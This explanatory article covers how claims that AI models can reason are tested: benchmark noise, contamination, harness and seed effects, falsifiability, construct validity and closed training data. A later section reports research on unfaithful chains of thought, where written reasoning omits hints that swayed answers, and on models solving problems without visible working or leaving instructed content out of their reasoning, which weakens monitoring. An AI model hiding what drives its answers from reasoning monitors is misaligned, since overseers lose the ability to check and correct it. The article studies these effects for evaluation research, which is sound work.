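# Testing claims that AI systems can reason: refutation and selective reporting

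## How reasoning in AI models is tested, and why results can mislead

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using statistical patterns learned from very large amounts of writing. Since chatbots built on these models reached the public in late 2022, researchers, companies and journalists have argued over whether the models can reason. A reasoning claim is a statement that an AI system has, or lacks, some ability to reach answers by working through steps. Both sides make such claims, and both usually base them on test scores.

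Most of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Benchmark results have also long influenced the field's direction. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), poor results on a US defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987 contributed to decades of low funding, and a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 started the boom that followed. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the limitations of benchmarks. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge".

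### What a reasoning model is

A reasoning model is an AI model trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these steps by their common name, "chains of thought".

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one. They began with a model that had no special training in reasoning and gave it problems with checkable answers. A template told the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second. A program then compared the final answer with the correct one, and training made the habits that led to correct answers more likely. Over the course of training, the average single-attempt score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (That model is history now, and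 current ones are far stronger.)

The reward depended only on the final answer and a format check, not on whether the steps were right. A correct answer from such a model is therefore evidence that it can get the answer, but weaker evidence that the written steps are sound or that they produced the answer. Guo and colleagues compared the model's score with the average score of the contest's human entrants. The entrants served as the baseline, which is the model or method (here, a group of people) that a new result is compared with.

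### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a laboratory wants to tell the public how well its new model reasons about science, and picks GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Between that decision and the published sentence lie a good many smaller ones. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine governments and the European Union, asks testers to begin by writing down what they want to measure. (Whether the chosen questions do measure it is a matter of construct validity.)

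Test results can depend on a model's version, the setting for how much reasoning it writes, and, if its weights are public, which company runs it, so the model's name alone does not identify what was tested. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond using different companies' servers. Some servers cut answers short, and others returned errors, which Epoch counted as wrong answers in that experiment. In one case the setting for reasoning effort never reached the server, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. A tester who missed this fault could have wrongly reported that extra reasoning does not help.

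Test scores can overstate a model's reasoning ability when its training data contains the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. The model can then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Ananya reports in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that OpenAI acknowledged contamination of its older model GPT-4 by parts of two well-known benchmarks. Faulty questions can instead make scores understate ability. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 43% across its first three tiers. A flawless mathematician would have scored about 57% on those tiers, and a reader could mistake such a score for a limit on ability.

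Epoch looked at four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond and found a different prompt wording in each. The default "temperature", a setting for how much randomness goes into each choice of word, was 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth. One open model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% when Epoch varied the prompt and temperature.

The **harness** is the software, prompts and tools through which a tester runs a model on a test. It hardly matters for multiple-choice questions but matters a great deal for programming tasks, where the model edits files and runs code. Epoch reports that changing only the harness moved scores on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. A momentary spike in memory use can also end a run that would otherwise have succeeded, according to engineers at Anthropic.

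Elicitation is the search for the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. With too little elicitation, a model looks weaker than it is. Testers can also fit the settings too closely to the test questions, so NAAIMES tells them to tune on one set of questions and report results on another. The guide counts skipping this step among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

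A model's output is partly random, so it may answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. The tester has to decide how many answers to collect and how to combine them. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, so pass@1 is the single-attempt score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also uses a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts are correct. Pass@k and pass^k can differ widely even when k is small. If a model answers a question six times and is right five times, its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the six answers include a right one. Its pass^4 is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four answers avoid the wrong one.

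A short script grades GPQA-Diamond by searching the output for a letter from A to D, and it may miss an answer in an unexpected format. For open questions, a second language model often marks the answers. Kelly and colleagues used one, and a later audit found that about 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been right. Researchers must also decide how to score refusals. Kelly and colleagues counted them as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points on their strictest measure.

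Evaluators summarize thousands of outputs in a single figure, which depends on how they combine the results. Epoch's index of model capabilities uses each model's highest score across settings because it aims to capture the upper end of ability. An average over the same runs would be lower, and equally honest if labelled. The wording used to report a score can also broaden the claim. "The model scored 77% on GPQA-Diamond" describes results on 198 questions, while "The model answers about 77% of questions like these" covers a much larger set. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* treats the two as separate quantities with different margins of error. "The model reasons at graduate level" is a broader claim than either. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by Ananya, has warned that beating humans on a benchmark named after an ability is not the same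 as beating them at the ability.

Many published scores can be reproduced. When Epoch AI reran GPQA-Diamond on models from 2023 to 2025, most of its scores closely matched the ones developers had reported. But GPQA-Diamond is about as simple to run as a benchmark gets, and scores can differ much more between runs when the test harness is complicated.

### How much of a score is luck

Suppose a model has a chance p of answering a question of a certain kind correctly, and the tester asks n of them, one attempt each. A single right-or-wrong outcome has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent outcomes divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and p:

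SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

In practice, testers use the observed score in place of p, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below that score to 1.96 above it (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*).

On a 30-question contest with a score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or about 9 points, which gives a 95% interval of 32% to 68%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points and the interval narrows to 47% to 53%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. Epoch's scores of 74% and 80% came from a set of 198 questions. At that size, a single run scoring near 77% has a standard error of 3 points, and the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 4.2 points. A 6-point gap is well within what chance produces, as Epoch also concluded.

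The AIME 2024 mathematics benchmark has 30 questions. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small models repeatedly on it and two other mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points and varied most on the smallest benchmarks. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs.

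*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports one small DeepSeek model's scores for each of sixteen seeds. The model's AIME 2024 scores ranged from 18.3% to 36.7%. The seed that scored highest on that contest scored 20.0% on the 2025 contest, while the seed that had scored lowest scored 26.7%, so choosing the best seed on one contest did not identify one that was better in general. The models in both studies are outdated in ability, and a stronger model's score has less room to vary (at 97% on 30 questions the standard error is about 3 points), but a difference of one question on that contest still changes the score by 3.3 points.

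More attempts per question make a score less noisy only up to a point, because the score also depends on which questions happened to be on the test. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from 0% to 100%. Four attempts per question halve the variance of the score compared with one attempt, and no number of attempts reduces it by more than two-thirds.

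The formula also requires the questions to be independent and reasonably numerous. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual calculation, which relies on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, the formula gives a standard error of zero for a model that gets 30 out of 30, even though the model might still miss other questions of the same kind.

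Leaderboards tend to omit statistical uncertainty. In one public comparison of many models, *evalci* (2026) found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. The standard error also covers only chance variation in the questions and answers sampled. It does not account for contamination or for prompts that the tester tried and discarded.

### Claims that could fail

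The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. The claim "The model shows signs of reasoning" is compatible with nearly any score. The claim "The model solves at least 80% of new problems of this kind on the first attempt" is falsifiable, because a score of 50% on a thousand such problems would refute it.

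A claim can be falsifiable in principle without ever facing a test likely to expose an error, so falsifiability alone means little. A severe test is one that the claim would probably fail if it were false. Passing a severe test supports the claim, but even a high score on a test that almost any system would pass adds very little support.

How severe a test was depends partly on details that are never reported. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 90 of 100 mathematics problems right, with a standard error of 3 points.

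Suppose first that the tester wrote 100 new problems, fixed one prompt and one set of settings in advance, ran the test once and published the only result, 90 correct answers. The claim that the model solves most problems of this kind is true and well supported, because a model that solved only half of them would almost never get 90 right.

Now suppose the tester tried twenty prompts, the scores averaged 80%, and only the best one appeared in print. "The model gets nine in ten right" is false, although every digit in the report is accurate. (The best of many tries tends to overstate the truth even when all the prompts are equally good.)

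Or suppose the problems were multiple choice, and the tester also ran the model on the answer options alone, without the questions. It scored 88%, and the tester left that out. The 90% is then no evidence of reasoning, because something in the options revealed the answers, though the model may still be able to do the mathematics. Milder versions of this have happened. Ananya describes a 2021 experiment in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave RoBERTa, an early language model, nonsensical versions of a common-sense test. It still got at least 60% right, where guessing would give 50%.

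The same 90% score can also be used to claim that a model cannot reason dependably, because it fails one problem in ten. That claim would be misleading if the model failed ten of 100 problems only because a length limit cut off its answers, and it scored 99% in an unpublished rerun with a higher limit.

### Hard proofs and easy mistakes

Current models make it easy to find evidence for whichever claim one prefers. Kelly and colleagues point to AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They also point to a reported formalization, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which bears on the distribution of prime numbers. One genuine success establishes that a model can do something at least once (an existence claim), but not how often it succeeds across a stated range of problems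 (a reliability claim).

Their own benchmark measures reliability. It has 544 simple prompts in families of four close variants; one prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. But when each model tried every variant four times, it got all sixteen answers right for only 85.8% of the families on average.

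Those error rates are weak evidence of how models do on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during construction. Most of the 18 models in the final results came out later, so the selection did not target them directly. Individual human testers, working without tools, also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original prompts right. Of the models' wrong answers, 73% were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, which are poor evidence of how well a model works through steps. On the mathematical and algorithmic families, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 98.3% on the strict sixteen-attempt measure. The mistakes that bear most directly on reasoning made up 8% of the wrong answers. In these, a model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook solution to a familiar puzzle after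 the researchers had changed a key detail.

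## Turning a reasoning claim into something that could be refuted

The sentence "This model can reason about mathematics" can mean at least four things: that the model once solved a hard problem, that it solves most problems of some kind, that it works through steps to reach an answer, or that it can handle problems unlike those in its training data. An observation that refutes one of these claims may not refute the others, so people can agree on every test result and still argue about whether the sentence is true.

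### Four claims behind one word

An existence claim needs only one genuine success. Failures cannot refute its loosest form, "Some model, given some prompt, can solve this problem", because an untried prompt might still work. Popper held that open-ended "there is" statements are unfalsifiable for this reason. The claim becomes refutable once it specifies a model, a harness and a number of attempts. For example, "Model M will solve this problem at least once in its next 100 attempts" is false if all 100 fail. Critics can also challenge the reported success by finding a mistake in the solution, an earlier publication of it, or a person who supplied the main idea.

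Successes, rather than failures, refute a claim that AI systems lack an ability. For example, a single success refutes "No language model can solve this problem", but no number of failures can prove it.

A reliability claim has to give a range of problems, a success rate, the number of attempts allowed and the harness. A score well below the stated rate, on problems drawn fairly from the range, then refutes it. The range is easy to leave vague. "University physics problems" might mean textbook exercises with one definite answer, or noisy laboratory measurements to analyse. If a model does badly on the measurements and its defender replies that nobody meant problems like those, the claim can no longer be refuted, because any failure could be excluded in the same way.

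A process claim is about how the model gets its answers. A high score is weak evidence for such a claim, because a rival explanation that doesn't involve the claimed ability, such as recalling the answer, may fit the score equally well. Testers learn more by interfering with the process, for example by altering a written step that the answer supposedly depends on. If the answer stays the same, that counts against the claim that the model worked it out in the way it appeared to.

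The remaining claim is about how far a model's success extends beyond its training data. A clear drop in accuracy on new problems would refute it if people find the new problems no harder than the old ones. Perturbation tests check for such a drop by changing details of known problems. Whoever makes the claim also has to specify how unfamiliar the problems are, since changing the numbers in an old exercise is a much smaller step than moving to a new branch of mathematics.

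One of these claims can be true of a system while another is false. A printed table of every product up to 1,000 × 1,000 is perfectly reliable within its range, but it works through no steps and is useless for 1,001 × 7. A careful student who slips in half of all long calculations is still working through steps. The student's errors refute the reliability claim but not the process claim, so a list of a model's mistakes does not by itself prove that the model doesn't reason.

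### What one proof can settle

In 2026 an OpenAI model proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as well-defined mathematics in four dimensions. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A committee of five scientists, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), examined it and wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced.

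At the start of November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the file's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim turned out to be "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

A valid proof can prove something other than what its author intended, as an invented example shows. Mathematicians do not know whether there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Someone stating in Lean that there are infinitely many might ask for two primes, beyond any given size, that are at most 2 apart, but forget to require that they be different. Any large prime paired with itself then qualifies. Lean would accept a correct proof of this statement, but the proof would show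 only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago.

With that check done, the Yang–Mills proof refutes the claim that no language model can prove a research result that experts had left open. Even ten thousand unreported failures would not change this, because they would not affect whether the proof is valid.

The same proof is almost no guide to the success rate. If a model has a chance p of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

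1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts, and a model that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance in five attempts. Readers who see only the finished proof cannot tell these models apart. Even if they knew that the model had succeeded on its only attempt, they could rule out only success rates below about 5% at the usual 95% confidence level, and only for the one problem that someone chose.

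Repeated failures also don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves it on 3% of attempts still has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

A Lean file does not record who chose the problem, proposed the strategy or wrote the prompts. The checker tests whether each step follows from what came before, regardless of who thought of it. Douglas and colleagues also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction. Human mathematicians build on earlier work too, so this does not undo the achievement, but it does mean the construction was not the model's alone.

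### Whether a test measures the ability

A formal proof can be checked directly, but most reasoning claims rest on benchmark scores, and someone has to show that those scores reflect the ability to reason. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a trait such as anxiety directly and have to infer it from questionnaires. A test can fall short by leaving out part of the ability or by also measuring something else.

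Broad claims need more supporting argument than narrow ones. The claim that "the model reasons well" requires a defence of every inference from the test problems to reasoning in general.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at how often benchmark designers give such a defence. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks.

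Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning the ability has many possible definitions or no clear one. So about 41% of the benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522) had a definition that researchers widely agree on. Without a definition, a low score cannot refute a claim about reasoning, because the claim's defenders can always answer that the benchmark measured something else. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

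The percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. On the 46 papers that two reviewers coded separately, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the gap between 16% and good practice is far too wide for disagreement among reviewers to explain. The review doesn't cover benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, or those that companies released without a conference paper.

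Some benchmark faults are easy to overlook. Contests such as AIME forbid calculators, so their problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on such problems would not predict how it handles larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) required answers in a particular format, so a model could lose marks for its formatting. When an ability has no agreed definition, the reviewers suggest stating what does not count, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. Stating this also identifies an observation that would refute the claim.

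Psychologists have long disagreed about what makes a test valid, and therefore about which evidence is decisive. Freiesleben (2026) compares three of these positions in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*.

Denny Borsboom's causal account, from 2004, requires that the ability exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. For a language model, this would mean that something inside the model amounts to reasoning and produces the right answers. Freiesleben considers this requirement too demanding for now. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition, but nothing comparable for an ability as broad as reasoning.

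Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score. The same score might justify expecting a model to pass similar exams but not trusting it with a legal case. This view requires no assumptions about what exists inside the model. Freiesleben objects that it gives researchers little help in working out what "reasoning" means.

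Freiesleben prefers the oldest of the three, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. They defined an ability by its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations among abilities and test results. For reasoning, Freiesleben borrows the network from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported theory of human mental abilities. Researchers would first list the narrow tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 or completing a syllogism, and build a benchmark for each. The reasoning score would be a weighted average of the benchmark scores. They would then test the network's predictions across many models. For instance, reasoning scores should rise with scores for working memory and be unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence.

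Those predictions can fail, as a refutable claim requires. But if reasoning scores turn out to be unrelated to working memory, the data alone do not show whether the benchmark is bad or the human theory does not fit language models. Freiesleben advises doubting the benchmark first. That is sensible while benchmarks are as weak as Bean and colleagues found, but always doing so would protect the theory from every result that contradicts it. Researchers can avoid this by writing down in advance which failed predictions would make them revise the theory.

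Model size also complicates comparisons of scores across models. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. If two unrelated skills both improve with size, their scores will rise together across a collection of small and large models. The scores then look like signs of one underlying ability, even though they are uncorrelated among models of equal size.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2026) argues that this has misled earlier attempts to extract abilities from benchmark scores. Social scientists used latent factor models, statistical tools from human intelligence research that explain many scores by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. These tools leave out the language model's size, so the main "ability" they find is largely a proxy for size. Computer scientists used scaling laws, which predict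 scores from a model's size or a summary of its other scores. Scaling laws leave out measurement error, so the abilities they find are hard to interpret and fit the original benchmarks too closely.

Kearns's "structured capabilities model" combines the two. It assumes that a model's size helps determine its abilities, which in turn determine its scores, allowing for measurement error. Kearns fitted all three approaches to results from a public leaderboard of open models. The combined version removed the dominant factor that had been standing in for size, and it predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law version did. Predicting such scores is a fairly severe test of a supposed ability. The method is harder to apply to the strongest current models because the companies that make them seldom publish their sizes.

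Kearns also suggests that many flawed benchmarks can together give a sound estimate, by the law of large numbers. This works when some errors raise scores and others lower them. If the training data contain the answers to most of the benchmarks, the errors all raise scores, and averaging more benchmarks does not reduce the bias.

### Closed data and missing transcripts

A claim can be perfectly definite and still be hard for anyone outside the company to check. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that recent claims of reasoning and discovery by language models fail Popper's test for this reason. (The paper appeared in January; Mossel retitled it *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* in June.)

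Companies keep much of their training data private, and the public has no tool for searching it. When a model produces an apparent discovery, outsiders cannot tell whether the idea was already in the data. Companies also keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Reports of discoveries generally omit failed attempts and the transcript of the conversation, which would show how much the scientists contributed through their prompts. Claims that AI sped up the work lack a comparison with what the same people could have done without it.

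Mossel would require researchers to make four things public:

- the training algorithm (T)
- the training data, with an effective tool for searching them (D)
- the resulting model (A)
- the full transcript of the interaction (P)

Anyone who claims that a model made scientists more efficient should also list the people involved, their effort and the main resources they used.

Mossel goes further than Popper by requiring that outsiders be able to make the observation that would refute the claim. "The model had never seen this proof" is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because a copy of the proof in the training data would refute it, but outsiders cannot inspect that data. How much this lack of access matters depends on the claim.

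| Claim | What an outsider needs | Mossel's items needed |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is correct and proves the announced theorem | The proof file, and experts to check its definitions | None |
| The model solves 80% of new problems of a stated kind | New problems, and access to a fixed version of the model | A, or lasting access to it |
| The model had never met the idea | A search of the training data, including paraphrases and translations | D |
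| The model worked without human help | Every prompt, including those from earlier chats that the model could draw on | P |
| The scientists worked faster with the model | Comparable work without the model | The four are not enough |

Testing a model on new problems largely avoids the difficulty of not knowing what was in its training data. A model cannot recall the answer to a problem written after its training ended, provided it cannot search the web. A low score on such problems therefore refutes a claim of reliability, whatever the training data contain. A high score is less conclusive evidence of reasoning, because a new problem may closely resemble thousands of old ones.

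Publishing the data would not settle every question of originality either. Mossel concedes that an idea might appear in the data in another formulation or language, where a search would miss it. A researcher with both T and D could remove the suspected sources, retrain the model and see whether it still finds the idea, but this would usually be too expensive for a large model. Specialists who know the published literature can spot borrowed ideas without access to the training data.

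Mossel's verdict is right about originality, the human share of the work and claims of greater speed, as long as the records stay closed. It goes too far for reasoning claims in general. It also applies to sceptics, which Mossel does not stress. A critic who says "the model was only repeating something it had read" without identifying a source has made a claim that is equally hard to refute while nobody can search the data.

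### Judging the steps as well as the answer

Process claims raise a further difficulty, because even with every transcript published, a tester sees only what the model wrote. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, offer a definition of reasoning intended for this situation. They treat reasoning as a search. Starting from an input x, the system moves through a series of intermediate states s, choosing each move f in the light of the state it has reached:

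s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

It halts at the first state that satisfies the stopping condition H(x, sₖ) = 1. The condition depends on the input, so the number of steps does too.

Finding the smallest factor of a number (other than 1) is a simple case. For 91, a person can try 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 before finding that 7 works. For 97, the person has to try everything up to 9 before concluding that the number is prime, because every composite number below 100 has a factor between 2 and 9. The number of steps therefore depends on the input. But someone who remembers that 91 is 7 × 13 can give the same answer without searching, and we cannot tell from the answer alone whether the person searched or remembered.

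Nwadike and colleagues separate reasoning from two other routes to a correct answer. "Memorization" is near-exact reproduction of text the model has seen. They use "comprehension" unusually, to mean finding the answer by learned association, without a chain of steps. For example, they quote a benchmark question about where Sammy might go to be "where the people were". A model can choose the option "populated areas" just by associating "populated" with "people". The route can also change with practice. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through a fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may complete a familiar pattern.

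They also give a theoretical reason for examining written steps. A language model produces each piece of text in one pass through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many dependent operations it can carry out in sequence during a pass, so it cannot run a search there whose length grows without limit as problems get larger. Writing removes this restriction because the model can read its earlier steps and continue from them. If a model is carrying out a long search, the written text is a natural place to look for it.

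Answers alone are the weakest evidence of reasoning, and written steps that nobody has tested add little. Checking the steps gives stronger evidence. Suppose a model answers two problems correctly, in five steps each, and a checker passes all five steps of one solution and four of the other. The model scores 100% on answers, but the average share of valid steps is 90%, and only 50% of the solutions have no invalid steps.

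A model could still write valid steps to justify an answer that it reached in some other way. Nwadike and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether the steps are faithful, that is, whether they reflect what the model relied on. A tester changes a number or removes a constraint partway through, and records how often the answer changes as it should. The researchers also suggest limiting the number of steps and plotting accuracy against the limit. A model that really searches should need more steps for harder problems.

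Tests of this sort have shown that the written steps are often a poor record of what influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, both without hints and with six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by the user. The study took 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases the hint influenced the answer, and Young checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. The rate ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another. (Earlier researchers had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both of them models from early 2025 and long since overtaken.)

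The exact rates are uncertain. Young notes that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart. When a model doesn't mention a hint it used, that shows only that its account is incomplete; the steps it did write may still have contributed to the answer. Nwadike and colleagues argue much the same and conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness and try to improve it, not give up on written steps.

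Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked for contradictions between a model's answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", and give reasoning to support each answer. At least one of those arguments must lead to a false conclusion.

Removing steps gives more varied results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports how often deleting a reasoning step changed the answer in 16 models. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, deleting a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative". For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks and 24% on the sixth, a set of medical questions. For DeepSeek-R1, it was above 90% on school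 mathematics and 40% on judging whether a text was positive or negative. That last task needs little working. A person asked to justify such a judgement step by step would also produce steps that made no difference, so a low figure there is no evidence that the model cannot reason when a problem requires it.

Current models also depend less on writing out their working. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, concludes that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of its experiments, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier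 was problems estimated to take about 6 minutes.

The institute also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words.

Models will probably continue to solve more problems without written steps. OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability increases when initial training makes models better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect.

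None of this contradicts the theory that Nwadike and colleagues rely on, because that theory limits searches that grow without bound and a competition problem is finite. They also accept that reasoning can take place internally. But the 40-minute result does undermine their choice of written steps as the main place to look for reasoning, since a tester who counted only visible working would have given GPT-6 Astra no credit for those solutions. The result does not show that the model was searching internally. A student needs 40 minutes, but a model trained on far more mathematics than any student has read may recognise in one pass what the student has to work out.

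Researchers have to look beyond the transcript to tell whether a model searched internally for an answer or recognized it. They can study the model's internal activity, though the mechanisms known so far are mostly narrow, or they can change the problem and see whether the answer changes as it should.

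## Trying to refute one's own hypothesis

Anyone who believes that a model can reason will easily find problems that it solves. These successes add little support if the model would have solved the problems even without reasoning. A printed multiplication table, for example, gives right answers until someone asks for a product it does not contain. A tester therefore needs a problem on which the rival explanations lead to different results.

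### Wason's 2-4-6 task

People often fail to look for problems with their own hypotheses. For *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. They wrote down sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they were highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

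One 19-year-old student's session went like this:

| Her move | Her reason or rule | Wason's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Two added each time | Fits |
| 14, 16, 18 | Even numbers in order | Fits |
| 20, 22, 24 | Same reason | Fits |
| 1, 3, 5 | Two added each time | Fits |
| Announces a rule | Start anywhere and keep adding two | Wrong |
| 2, 6, 10 | The middle number is the mean of the others | Fits |
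| 1, 50, 99 | Same reason | Fits |
| Announces a rule | The middle number is the mean of the others | Wrong |
| 3, 10, 17 | Seven added each time | Fits |
| 0, 3, 6 | Three added each time | Fits |
| Announces a rule | Neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount | Wrong |
| 12, 8, 4 | The same number subtracted each time | Does not fit |
| Announces a rule | The same number added each time | Wrong |
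| 1, 4, 9 | Any three numbers in order of size | Fits |
| Announces a rule | Any three numbers in order of size | Correct |

Her first four sets fitted both "add two" and "increasing order", so the answers could not help her choose between them. She then announced three rules that all described evenly spaced numbers in different words. She finally tried 1, 4, 9, which are not evenly spaced, and because the set fitted, even spacing could not be the rule.

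Six of the 29 students got the rule right on their first announcement, 22 began with a wrong rule, and one never announced any. The 22 had tried an average of 3.7 sets before their first announcement, against 8 for the six who started right. The six had also tried far more sets that conflicted with their own stated reasons. Their ratio of conflicting to agreeing sets averaged 1.79, against 0.24 for the others. After Wason rejected a rule, the student's next set still fitted it more than half the time.

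These students at least had someone to tell them they were wrong. Wason pointed out that real life has no such authority. A researcher who is wrong about why a model succeeds can go on collecting successes for years.

### When an expected success can still refute

Many readers took the lesson to be that we should test cases our hypothesis says will not fit. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that this is not the same as testing the cases most likely to prove us wrong. The two coincide in Wason's task only because the students' usual guess lies entirely inside the true rule. Take the hypothesis "numbers that go up by two each time", and suppose that the true rule could vary:

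| True rule | How the hypothesis relates to it | Sets that can refute the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | Only sets expected not to fit (2, 4, 7 turns out to fit) |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Only sets expected to fit (1, 3, 5 turns out not to) |
| Three even numbers | Partly overlaps | Either kind (1, 3, 5 does not fit; 4, 6, 2 does) |

Any set expected to fit would refute the hypothesis at once if the hypothesis had nothing in common with the truth, and no set would refute it if the two were identical.

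Someone who claims that a model solves 95% of problems in a stated range can test that claim by giving the model more problems from the range. But suppose a critic finds that a model fails word problems containing irrelevant details, and concludes that the details cause the failures. Adding details also makes a problem longer, so if the model fails all long problems, every further problem with added details will seem to support the critic's explanation. To test it, the critic has to try long problems without irrelevant details.

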